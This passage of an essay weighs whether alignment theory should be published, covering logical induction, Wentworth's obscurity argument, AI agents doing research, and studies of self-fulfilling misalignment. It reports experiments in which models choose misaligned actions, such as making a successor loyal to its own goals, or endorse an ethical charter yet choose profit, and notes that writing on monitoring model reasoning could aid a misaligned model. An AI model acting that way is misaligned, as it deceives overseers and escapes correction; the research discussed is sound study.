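which raises the price of whatever the firm wants to buy, lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, and keeps everything between zero and one dollar. Brouwer's fixed point theorem says that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm doesn't trade at all, except perhaps to buy at a full dollar or sell at zero, and neither can make a profit in any world.

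The theorem requires the firm's orders to change smoothly as prices change, so the paper allows only traders that behave this way. For example, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is 40 cents, so traders should buy, and false if its price is 60 cents, so they should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no stable price, but a trader whose orders change gradually will neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

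A computer can't always write down the exact fixed point, so MarketMaker searches through lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. Since $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots$ never exceeds 1, the firm never makes more than a dollar in total. The firm therefore doesn't exploit the market, so no individual trader does either.

MarketMaker searches by brute force. If the firm's orders mentioned only a hundred sentences, and MarketMaker tried only prices in whole cents, there would be $101^{100}$ possible price lists, more than $10^{200}$. The real task gets harder every day, because the firm takes on more traders and the permitted gain halves. Better ways to look for fixed points exist than trying every list, but the problem is hard in general.

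Speed is one of several obstacles to using the algorithm. Many of its guarantees describe what happens eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes, so they are little help in judging whether the prices on day 1,000 are any good. The algorithm also has no way to decide which questions to spend time on. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call it a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" account of the problem.

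An engineer who wanted to use logical induction would need to replace its search with a fast method, choose a manageable set of traders, and check whether any of the guarantees still held. Most of the resulting system would be the engineer's own work, and it would still have to outperform the obvious alternative, a neural network trained on existing proofs.

The difficulty of using logical induction is a better explanation than obscurity for why it stayed in theory. In *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told his blog's readers about a "major 130-page paper" and explained the market in it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) condensed the argument into a much shorter paper. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), also a theoretical work, calls the construction the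 "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. Plenty of capable people could have found logical induction and tried to build something with it.

That applies only to the algorithm. The idea behind it is that many small predictors betting against each other can produce good probabilities. An engineer could use that idea without any of the theorems, and others might not be able to trace the resulting system back to the paper.

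### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

MIRI worried about work that no engineer could run mainly because others might borrow ideas from it. Soares's comparisons with interval arithmetic and probability theory are easier to judge with the details filled in.

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges. If a plot of land is between 20 and 21 metres long and between 30 and 31 metres wide, its area is between 600 and 651 square metres. For positive numbers the rule is

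$$[a, b] \times [c, d] = [ac,\ bd]$$

and the computer rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so that the true answer always lies inside. This takes two multiplications where ordinary arithmetic takes one, so the guarantee makes the calculation slower. If alignment theory turned out like this, Soares would want MIRI to spread it as widely as possible and encourage capabilities researchers to use it.

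Probability theory is the worrying case. A modern image classifier gives each label a probability, and training commonly adjusts the network to reduce

$$-\log p(\text{correct label})$$

averaged over many pictures. An engineer can call this function from a software library without knowing where it comes from. But it is an application of maximum likelihood, a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher developed in the early twentieth century, long before anyone could train a network on photographs. Soares adds that researchers still think about their algorithms in these terms.

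MIRI doubts that anyone can tell in advance which of the two a new insight will resemble. The difference depends on what other people do with the insight, perhaps five or ten years later, and may not be apparent from the theorem itself. Soares also expects that a successful theory of alignment would identify very general concepts that capture how optimization actually works. Such concepts would probably also be useful to people who want more powerful optimizers. He concludes that insights close to alignment should be treated as possibly relevant to capabilities until someone shows otherwise, and this is partly why MIRI withholds results by default.

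Taken alone, the unpredictability argument is too broad. It would also justify withholding new results in topology, since nobody can predict their consequences either, yet hardly anyone thinks topologists should keep their work to themselves. Alignment theory differs from topology because its subject, how a powerful reasoner works and how to direct it, is so close to that of capabilities research. The argument is therefore stronger for a theory of how agents learn than for a puzzle about how they should treat copies of themselves.

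This protection also depends on timing. Soares thought that if the deep learning methods of 2018 were already close to producing AGI, a new theory would have little time to influence capabilities, and most of its effect would come from whatever it offered directly to deep learning systems. He considered short timelines plausible, but people at MIRI disagreed about them, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

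The effort needed to use a theory can also change. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which other scientists struggled to use. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same understanding in a few equations. Soares compares most of MIRI's current work to Faraday's notebooks, and says there is little to gain from pressing it on people before somebody has distilled it. He hopes this distillation will happen, because AI developers can't apply a theory they don't understand. A distilled theory is easier for everyone to use, so difficulty offers less protection as the work succeeds.

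### "Nobody cares"

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth put the second premise bluntly when he wrote that, by default, nobody cares. He said that the typical paper gets almost no citations apart from its author's own, that most people who do cite it haven't read all of it, and that typically nobody makes any effort to use a new result. Wentworth thinks this lack of interest is, and mostly should be, the main way alignment theory avoids advancing capabilities.

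He presents these as impressions and offers no measurements. He also says he doesn't much trust his own judgement about security. But his explanation doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Most theoretical ideas, including most that sound good to intelligent people, do very little in practice. The few that do work usually need months of development, often some further insight, and sometimes other technology that doesn't exist yet. People who build machine-learning systems know this, so they sensibly ignore theory until they see evidence that it works.

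The theory-practice gap therefore protects in two ways. It slows down anyone who is trying to apply an idea, and it discourages people from passing the idea on. A little arithmetic shows how much the second effect could matter. Suppose each person who takes an interest in an idea interests $r$ others on average. If $m$ people read it first and $r$ is less than 1, the expected total is

$$\frac{m}{1 - r}$$

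With 20 initial readers and $r = 0.5$, the idea reaches about 40 people and then dies out. With $r = 0.9$ it reaches about 200. If $r$ rises above 1, the idea may keep spreading until it runs out of people to interest.

In Wentworth's account, an impressive demonstration is what usually pushes an idea's reproduction number above 1. A working demo shows engineers that somebody has already put the idea into practice and that it can be useful to them now. Reputation also helps, because people will look at untested ideas from someone with high status or a record of interesting work. Wentworth worries less about ideas that have been public for a while. If an idea hasn't caught on by then, another mention probably won't change that, unless the person mentioning it has a very large following.

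He concludes that theorists can mostly stop worrying about privacy if three conditions hold:

- They don't publish impressive demonstrations.
- They aren't well known outside alignment research.
- The work won't immediately or directly advance capabilities by a lot.

The last condition is there because even a small audience may be too large when a result gives an immediate gain. One reader out of 40 can build a demonstration that gets everyone else interested. Wentworth would not publish such a result, and might not show it to anyone.

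He acknowledges two further weaknesses. If the work does attract attention, nothing else keeps it from spreading. The protection also lasts only while the author remains obscure, since a theorist who becomes famous in five years will draw readers to everything they wrote before. Most of that work will turn out to be harmless, so the attention will do no damage. The need to stay obscure matters mainly when the earlier work was unusually important, which is also when the author would have most reason to want recognition.

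The ban on demonstrations also makes it awkward to test whether a method works. One reader asked Wentworth to imagine a method that lets an image-recognition network flag pictures unlike anything in its training data. To find out whether the method works on a large scale, the inventor has to run the same test that would make people notice it, which raises the question of whether to run it and tell no one. Wentworth's essay recommends something like this for doubtful cases. The inventor would keep the idea private long enough to try it on a limited problem, and publish it if it turns out not to matter.

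The field's habits also add some obscurity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community that trains, funds and publishes its own researchers, largely outside the usual academic system. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work, says that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. An engineer who reads only conference papers will therefore miss a good deal of alignment theory. But people who move between AI companies and safety groups can carry ideas in both directions, and Hilton himself used to work at OpenAI.

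### Readers who know what to look for

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, accepted that most engineers ignore theory but worried about the few pioneers who are trying to invent the next major approach to AI. He compared AI research to a contest to build the fastest man-made object, in which a train holds the record and the newspapers are full of a rival's better train. Someone trying to build the first rocket, who can't finish it without better heat-resistant tiles, would ignore the news about trains and read the obscure literature on tiles.

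Wentworth first gave three reasons to doubt that a pioneer would use his work. The pioneer would have to find work that hardly anyone shares. Anyone who found it through him would probably also come across a lot of writing about the dangers of AI, and would have to recognize the work's value without a demonstration. Wentworth then decided that these reasons were too weak. There was so little technical work on abstraction that anyone who searched for it could easily find his. Reading about alignment doesn't guarantee that a person will take it seriously, and Byrnes remarked that he picks up useful ideas from thinkers such as Yann LeCun while ignoring what they say about alignment. A good researcher could probably recognize the theory they needed after a few days with it. Wentworth conceded that his defence was weaker against pioneers than against most people.

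Wentworth didn't decide to stop publishing. He thought that someone who already knows what to look for would work out the key ideas with or without him, so he would rather use his obscure papers to recruit such people. He had his younger self in mind. This reasoning fits poorly with the concession. If so few people work on abstraction that a pioneer would end up reading his papers, they might save that pioneer a lot of time.

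The first person to develop a difficult theory matters much more for capability externalities than for misuse. A criminal who wants to do harm this year won't spend years developing a theory when easier methods are available. A researcher at a well-funded company may spend those years, with no bad intentions, and one success is enough to draw in others. Szilard similarly worried about the few physicists who could build on the fission papers.

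Byrnes suggested that the ideal policy would be to work out the whole path to AGI, tell no one, and then withhold everything on that path, whether or not it looks useful today. He admitted that working out the path is rather difficult.

### The price of staying obscure

Another objection is that the "nobody cares" model is self-defeating. One theorist who replied to Wentworth didn't expect to build an aligned AGI alone, so the research could only do good if other people used it. Other researchers also need to build on the work, and many of the best candidates are computer scientists who have never heard of it. Some researchers, including the theorist, want recognition, which a field can't offer while it tries to stay unnoticed.

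Wentworth answered that useful work can reach the right people without becoming famous. People who think hard about alignment will run into its central questions and look for answers, while engineers who are only trying to make models more powerful are much less likely to ask them. Wentworth agreed that some steps might need a large community, but thought these mostly involved tools for studying trained networks, which could spread without the underlying theory. The theorist replied that if alignment research stays obscure, a group that might have used it could build an unaligned AGI.

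Wentworth's answer works only if the people who would use a theory for safety are better at finding it than the people who would use it for capabilities. Byrnes's pioneers are a problem for that assumption because they are also looking for foundations. The theorist who made the objection openly accepted the risk that theoretical progress might bring AGI sooner, but argued that AGI developed from theory has a better chance of going well than AGI developed by trial and error, especially if the theory also helps with alignment.

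### When most of an insight is already public

The model also works less well when results accumulate. Suppose a theorist publishes whenever a piece of work looks harmless, which is 95% of the time. Eventually they combine the published pieces with a new insight, see that the result would clearly advance capabilities, and keep the last step secret. Another of Wentworth's readers pointed out that by then perhaps 95% of what anyone needs is already public, and some other researcher may supply the rest without noticing its importance. The same reader expected outsiders to be studying the field closely by that time. A different reader added that a theorist's work may be only a small part of a long chain, and someone further along may build the demonstration.

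Wentworth disagreed about how much the published part would help. He guessed that publishing 95% of the insights behind a system would reduce the average time before anyone outside his circle built it by perhaps 10%. Publishing all of them might reduce it by only 20%, as long as he gave no impressive demonstration. He compared this to a software library. Nobody uses a library that is 95% complete, and a programmer who needs the same function will probably write it from scratch. Even a finished library attracts few users if nobody shows what it can do.

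These percentages are guesses, and whether they are reassuring depends on how long the system would otherwise take to build. If it would take ten years, a 10% reduction brings it forward by a year, which is longer than the six months Bostrom's hypothetical developers needed to design and test a control mechanism.

Google withheld its quantum circuits but announced that an attack needing fewer resources existed, and Schrottenloher filled the gap within about two months. Wentworth's estimate assumes that nobody makes such an announcement, so the episode is weaker evidence against the library analogy than it first appears. It supports his warning about demonstrations and shows that withholding the missing 5% may give little protection once somebody has given a demonstration.

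These estimates all concern human readers, who have limited time, whereas an AI system can search a whole literature. Even for human readers, Wentworth accepted the central part of the objection. He believes solving alignment requires a detailed understanding of nearly all the main components of intelligence, so any team able to do it could easily build an AGI. If that is right, the theory that would help most with alignment is also the most likely to matter for capabilities. Most of what he publishes may never matter to anyone, giving him no reason to regret it, but he is most likely to regret publishing the work that turns out to be useful.

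## AI systems as readers and users of theory

Wentworth's "nobody cares" model describes people, who have little time and good reasons to ignore most of what they could read. One reader of his essay pointed out that the model fails for an AI system that learns from the text, because the system has time to read everything. AI systems can also do some of the work that makes theory slow to use, since they now write code, run experiments and prove theorems, often far more cheaply than people can.

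### Automated research on problems with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built teams of AI agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). All ten have public benchmarks, so a program could score every attempt.

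The work on each fault began with reading. Four agents surveyed the published methods and wrote a shared summary. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the summary and the scores so far, chose a method, wrote it up as a short paper, and trained the faulty model for about half an hour on a single graphics processor (GPU). The agents could read and extend one another's code, but the rules barred them from copying a stronger model's answers. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

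$$\frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

where $b$ is the original model's result, $s$ is the new one and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the leading method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

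An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and the researchers cost $150. A simple calculation shows why that matters for the theory-practice gap. If trying an idea costs $c$, success would be worth $V$, and the chance of success is $p$, the idea is worth trying when

$$p > \frac{c}{V}$$

Suppose an idea takes 500 hours to try and would be worth a million dollars if it worked. An engineer paid $150 an hour should ignore it unless it has at least a 7.5% chance of working. For an AI agent that costs $4 an hour, the threshold falls to 0.2%. Engineers ignore theory because most of it fails, but that is a much weaker reason when a failed attempt costs $2,000 instead of $75,000. This example leaves out the cost of hardware and assumes that the agent can do the work in the same time.

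Even if AI agents can try a theory with little effort, an obscure theory doesn't benefit if they never try it. Chen and colleagues' agents mostly followed the dominant literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published approach, and on power-seeking, 95% used the same family of training methods. So agents may neglect unfashionable work much as engineers do.

But that habit is easy to change. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, well above the ratings of the human ideas. Its benchmark scores were as good or better. In a separate audit based on simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. An agent told to find something new has more reason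 to look through neglected papers.

### Research on open questions

Benchmarks made all of this possible, and a new theory rarely comes with one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research with no score to improve. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for GPUs to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

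The agents completed all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues polled beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, close to the original authors' own, but abandoned them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Neither agent spent half of its model budget. Automated reviewers found many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

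Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. The failures still matter for theory in particular, because if a first practical version of logical induction performed badly, its builder would have to decide whether the idea or the implementation was at fault. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Byrnes's pioneers would be more likely to persist, because they already have some idea of what they are looking for.

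### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Turning a theory into a working method can also require new mathematics, as it would for logical induction. AI systems have become much better at producing new mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

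Some of the manuscripts OpenAI released contained errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the first withdrawals came less than 24 hours after the release. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others, and that OpenAI revised 14 more.

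About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics papers came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but worries about the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. OpenAI claims that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model.

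Lean can confirm a formal proof without showing that the accompanying paper contains the same argument. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem. The article also covers three further claims OpenAI made on 26 October, including a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain hard problems. If the disproof holds, it could matter to anyone looking for faster algorithms, although it doesn't provide one for every such problem.

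Alignment theory is harder to check than a mathematical conjecture, because a theorem can be correct while its definitions miss what people care about. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that alignment research includes many "fuzzy tasks" that are hard to supervise. Automated researchers could therefore produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This is a bigger obstacle to using a theory for safety than to using it for speed, because a company can time a system to see whether it is faster but has no comparable test of whether a definition of "aligned" is right.

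These studies suggest that AI has reduced the effort of putting theory into practice much more for some steps than for others. Coding and testing now take little effort, and so do many proofs. Choosing a worthwhile simplification, and persisting with it after early failures, still seems difficult for agents. None of the studies gave agents a piece of alignment theory and measured how close they came to building a useful system. Running such a test with a promising theory would again raise the question of whether to do the demonstration in secret.

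### Obscure ideas and rapid responses

In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing open problems. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent mathematical literature without properly citing them. The model may have absorbed those ideas from the papers or worked them out independently.

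Neither explanation supports relying on obscurity to keep theoretical ideas from being used. If the model learned the ideas from little-read papers, the ideas became useful without any human engineer choosing to read those papers. If the model rediscovered the ideas, keeping the papers private would have made little difference. Missing citations also make it harder for theorists to find out that their work has contributed to something.

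AI may also weaken Wentworth's argument that publishing 95% of the insights behind a system does little to help anyone else finish it. If the missing 5% is a proof, a model may now be able to finish it in days. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned that even a rumour about someone's research "can trigger a massive amount of AI-powered effort" on the same problem. He thought researchers might stop sharing promising directions as a result. However, Tao was describing a famous problem with a million-dollar prize, and a rumour about infra-Bayesianism would attract much less effort.

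### How text about AI affects models

Models also learn from alignment writing. Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text. Some then add midtraining, a shorter stage that uses more carefully selected text, before post-training. If much of that text describes AI systems that lie or seize power, a model might learn to expect such behaviour from an AI and then produce it. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

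Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The models differed mainly in the text about AI that they learned from. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. For two more, the researchers added synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems, which behaved badly in one model's text and well in the other's. These additions made up about 1% of the training text.

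They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices each model made before post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Scenarios that they did not cover |
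|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good behaviour had a large effect, even on scenarios they didn't cover, while documents about bad behaviour had a small effect that didn't extend to other scenarios. All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove.

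Choosing between two written options is very different from acting on a goal, and training was too expensive to repeat each run and measure chance variation. OpenAI researchers tried the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini, in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. They added about 340 million tokens of good or bad examples, then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code, without safety training.

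On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models still differed in the expected order, though by less. On more realistic chat tests, the models trained on good and bad examples mostly scored similarly, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. One possible explanation is that any discussion of alignment makes the subject more salient to a model, whether the examples are good or bad.

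*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) examined how easily later training can override what a model has read. A model had to choose crews for a fictional shipping business, either by following an ethical charter or by maximizing profit. The largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, first read 190 million tokens about the charter, then saw 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In later tests where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%, yet in conversation the model discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

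AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI progress, considers pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment, and these results together fit that view. Tice and colleagues' results are still a reason to take training text seriously, particularly for smaller models and for behaviour that post-training doesn't address.

Theory papers are probably among the kinds of alignment writing that least influence the models trained on them. At about 800 tokens a page, the 130-page paper on logical induction contains roughly 100,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 50,000 times as much text to their models' pretraining data. Their documents also showed AI systems making choices, which the logical induction paper's proofs about market prices don't do. Baines and colleagues found that replacing demonstrations of a rule with descriptions of it made midtraining less effective.

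### What models might learn from theory

Commenters on Wentworth's essay debated what AI systems might learn from alignment work as much as how it might affect their behaviour. The reader who raised the subject thought it was usually good for alignment work to end up in training data, because it could make AI systems better at alignment research relative to capabilities research, but worried that some of it could help a system understand how to deceive people. Another commenter noted that only models used for alignment work would provide this benefit, and asked whether some texts might lead to a dangerous model months sooner.

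One commenter argued that training text has very little influence. A system capable of taking over the world could come up with the ideas itself, and a small amount of text wouldn't change its motives if it strongly wanted to take over. A second commenter also considered training text a minor concern, but thought theory might matter more at an intermediate stage, when a system can reason about its own values but can't foresee every way this reasoning might go wrong. Such a system might reach a mistaken conclusion about what it values and then build a successor based on that mistake.

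Some evidence suggests that reading helps automated alignment research. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement, down from 29.4%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each figure comes from a single run. The agents consulted the survey while working, so the result doesn't show what they would have gained from seeing the same papers in training. The survey also covered practical methods, which are easier to apply than decision theory.

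The claim that a capable system would find the ideas for itself has become more plausible now that models can produce new mathematics. It applies to helpful ideas as well as dangerous ones, so it also reduces the expected benefit of putting alignment theory into training data. But it hardly applies to facts that a system couldn't work out by reasoning, such as which safeguards a particular company uses.

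Baines and colleagues' results suggest that a model can keep knowledge after losing the motive that the knowledge was supposed to support. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, their model sometimes quoted the charter word for word while reasoning and then chose profit anyway. A model might similarly learn a great deal about alignment without becoming more aligned. The risk from a theorist's text therefore depends mostly on what a model that already had bad aims would learn from it. Such a model would learn from logical induction how an ideal reasoner might assign probabilities. Detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning could be more useful to it, and Tice and colleagues cite such writing as an example of text that developers may still want to filter out of training data.

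## Weighing safety gains against capability gains

The third premise in the case for publishing is that alignment theory adds more to safety than to capabilities. Nobody has a unit that measures both, so this can't be checked directly. One of Wentworth's readers recalled a rule of thumb that avoids the problem by counting a paper as good if its balance of alignment to capabilities is better than the average for all current AI research. Much of that research, such as work on faster chips, does nothing for alignment, so almost any paper that contributes something to alignment would pass.

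Wentworth didn't accept the rule on its own, because meeting it isn't enough to avoid disaster. A comment in the same discussion then turned the idea into a small model that helps show who can rely on it.

### A model of the ratio

Let a paper add $a$ units of alignment and $c$ units of capability. Powerful AI arrives when the world has produced another $K$ units of capability, and it is safe if the world has also produced another $A$ units of alignment by then. Everyone else produces $r$ units of alignment for each unit of capability.

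Without the paper, the others produce all $K$ units of capability themselves, and the total alignment when AI arrives is $rK$. With the paper, they produce only $K - c$ units before AI arrives, so the total is

$$a + r(K - c) = rK + (a - rc)$$

The paper adds $a$ but costs $rc$, the alignment research that others would have done if AI had arrived a little later. It increases the total when

$$\frac{a}{c} > r$$

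This rule of thumb suits a theorist who has a good estimate of $r$ but little idea how much alignment or capability is still missing.

Another theorist might have a view on how hard both problems are, but not on what the rest of the world will do. Without the paper, AI is safe if $r$ is at least $A/K$. With it, AI is safe if $r$ is at least $(A-a)/(K-c)$. The paper helps if it lowers this requirement, which happens when

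$$\frac{a}{c} > \frac{A}{K}$$

A paper can have a better ratio than the rest of the world and still fall short of the ratio that safety requires. Suppose $a = 0.05$ and $c = 0.5$, so the paper's ratio is 0.1. If $r = 0.02$, that is five times the ratio for the rest of the world. But if $K = 100$ and $A = 20$, safety requires a ratio of 0.2. The paper raises the total alignment on arrival from 2 units to 2.04, and 20 are needed, so AI is unsafe with or without the paper.

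Suppose the theorist is unsure of $r$. Publishing the paper raises the minimum $r$ needed for safety from 0.2 to about 0.2005. If the true value were 0.2002, publishing would make a safe outcome unsafe, and there is no value of $r$ at which it would make an unsafe outcome safe.

A small paper can change the outcome only if the world was going to end up very close to the threshold between success and failure. In that case, other people must be producing about 0.2 units of alignment for each unit of capability, so a paper with a ratio of 0.1 is worse than the research it displaces. A theorist who believes the field is far behind therefore has little reason to be reassured when a paper beats the field's average ratio.

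Another commenter reached nearly the same requirement by different reasoning. He suggested dividing the fraction of the remaining alignment problem that a paper solves by the fraction of the remaining capabilities problem that it solves, and checking whether the result exceeds one. In the example, the paper solves 0.25% of the first and 0.5% of the second, so it fails. He thought a paper had to pass this test to be helpful, but that passing wasn't enough while other people kept doing pure capabilities research.

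The ratio hardly matters to an extreme pessimist, who expects the world to fall far short of solving alignment and hopes for some unforeseen rescue. Such a person should want all research to slow down, to allow more time for a rescue, and so should count any $c$ against a paper.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that progress accumulates in interchangeable units, which its proposer admitted was dubious. Alignment theory often doesn't progress this way. Ten partial results towards a mathematical definition of everyone's interests may be worth nothing until an eleventh completes it, and no number of better content filters would substitute for the definition. The model also holds $r$ fixed, although research results might change it by attracting people to alignment, as a good theorem might, or to capabilities, as a good demonstration might.

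It also assumes that someone can estimate $a$ and $c$. For logical induction, both are most likely close to zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. If the theory turns out to matter, both could be large, since Soares and Wentworth expect the most useful alignment theory to help capabilities too.

This link between $a$ and $c$ limits how much the second premise can support the third. The numbers in the example could be averages for a theory that has a 5% chance of mattering and would add 1 unit of alignment and 10 of capability if it did. The 95% chance that it is irrelevant reduces both averages by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 0.1. Obscurity therefore makes a paper's expected effects smaller but does not improve a bad ratio.

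### Trying to measure it

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, recommends measurements that roughly correspond to $a$ and $c$ for a trained model. The guide also has a questionnaire that a theorist could answer. One question is whether a project advances safety as a consequence of advancing other capabilities.

The 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, on which Hendrycks and Mazeika also worked, examined benchmarks instead of individual methods. It combined each language model's results on standard capability tests into a single score, then calculated how strongly that score correlated with the models' scores on various safety benchmarks. If the correlation is close to 1, more capable models nearly always look safer on that benchmark, and a company can report progress on safety just by building a bigger model.

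A co-author summarized the result in a comment on *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), an essay about how alignment research has contributed to capabilities. About half the safety benchmarks, including those measuring alignment with human preferences, correlated strongly with general capabilities.

A strong correlation between a safety score and general capabilities suggests that ordinary capabilities research would have raised the score anyway. This helps judge counterfactual impact, but it doesn't show how a particular safety method affects capabilities. A method could improve a strongly correlated score without making the model more capable in general, or improve an uncorrelated score and make the model much more capable as a side effect. Detecting such side effects requires the kind of before-and-after test that *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends.

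Neither approach can score a proof, because a proof comes with no model to test. The theorist could wait until somebody builds a model based on it, but the scores would also reflect the engineer's choices, and the proof would probably have been public for years by then.

The co-author thinks this counts against theory. In his view, intuitive arguments like those in alignment theory have produced little and predicted experiments badly, so researchers should report correlations instead of arguing in words that their work is relevant. Theorists can't report such correlations, and it's reasonable to trust an unmeasured claim less than a measured one, but ignoring all unmeasurable work would have meant ignoring Turner's paper on plutonium.

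### The overhang argument

The ratio model measures how much progress is made but not how quickly. Some researchers think speed matters so much that a capability gain today can do little harm, or even some good. They worry about an overhang, which builds up when people neglect one ingredient of AI progress while the others keep growing. When someone supplies the missing ingredient, capabilities jump, leaving little time to react.

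Paul Christiano (2023), the founder of the Alignment Research Center, made a detailed version of this case in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* to defend publishing evaluations of language model agents. These agents carry out a task by calling a language model many times in a row. Companies were then spending billions on larger models. Christiano reasoned that if they were spending only millions on agents, cheap improvements to agents would pile up like "dry tinder", and investors would seize on them all at once when they noticed.

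His guesses fit into a short calculation. Suppose work on agents brings AI progress forward by one day now, but slows it later by $g$ days because it has used up some of the easy improvements. Let a day later on, when AI is very powerful, be worth $v$ times as much as a day now. The net benefit, measured in present days, is

$$gv - 1$$

Christiano guessed that $g$ was about 0.5 and $v$ about 2, which makes the benefit zero. He was open to values of $g$ from 0 to 0.9, which, with $v = 2$, would give a range from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. He thought $v$ might be much higher than 2 in many cases, because researchers could then study systems closer to the dangerous ones, and because governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. With $v = 4$ and $g = 0.5$, the trade gains one day.

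According to a footnote, the average of $g$ over every kind of progress must be zero, since bringing everything forward by a day brings powerful AI forward by a day. The argument therefore doesn't justify speeding up everything. If neglected areas have a positive $g$, well-funded ones must have a negative $g$. Christiano put software above zero and computer hardware well below it.

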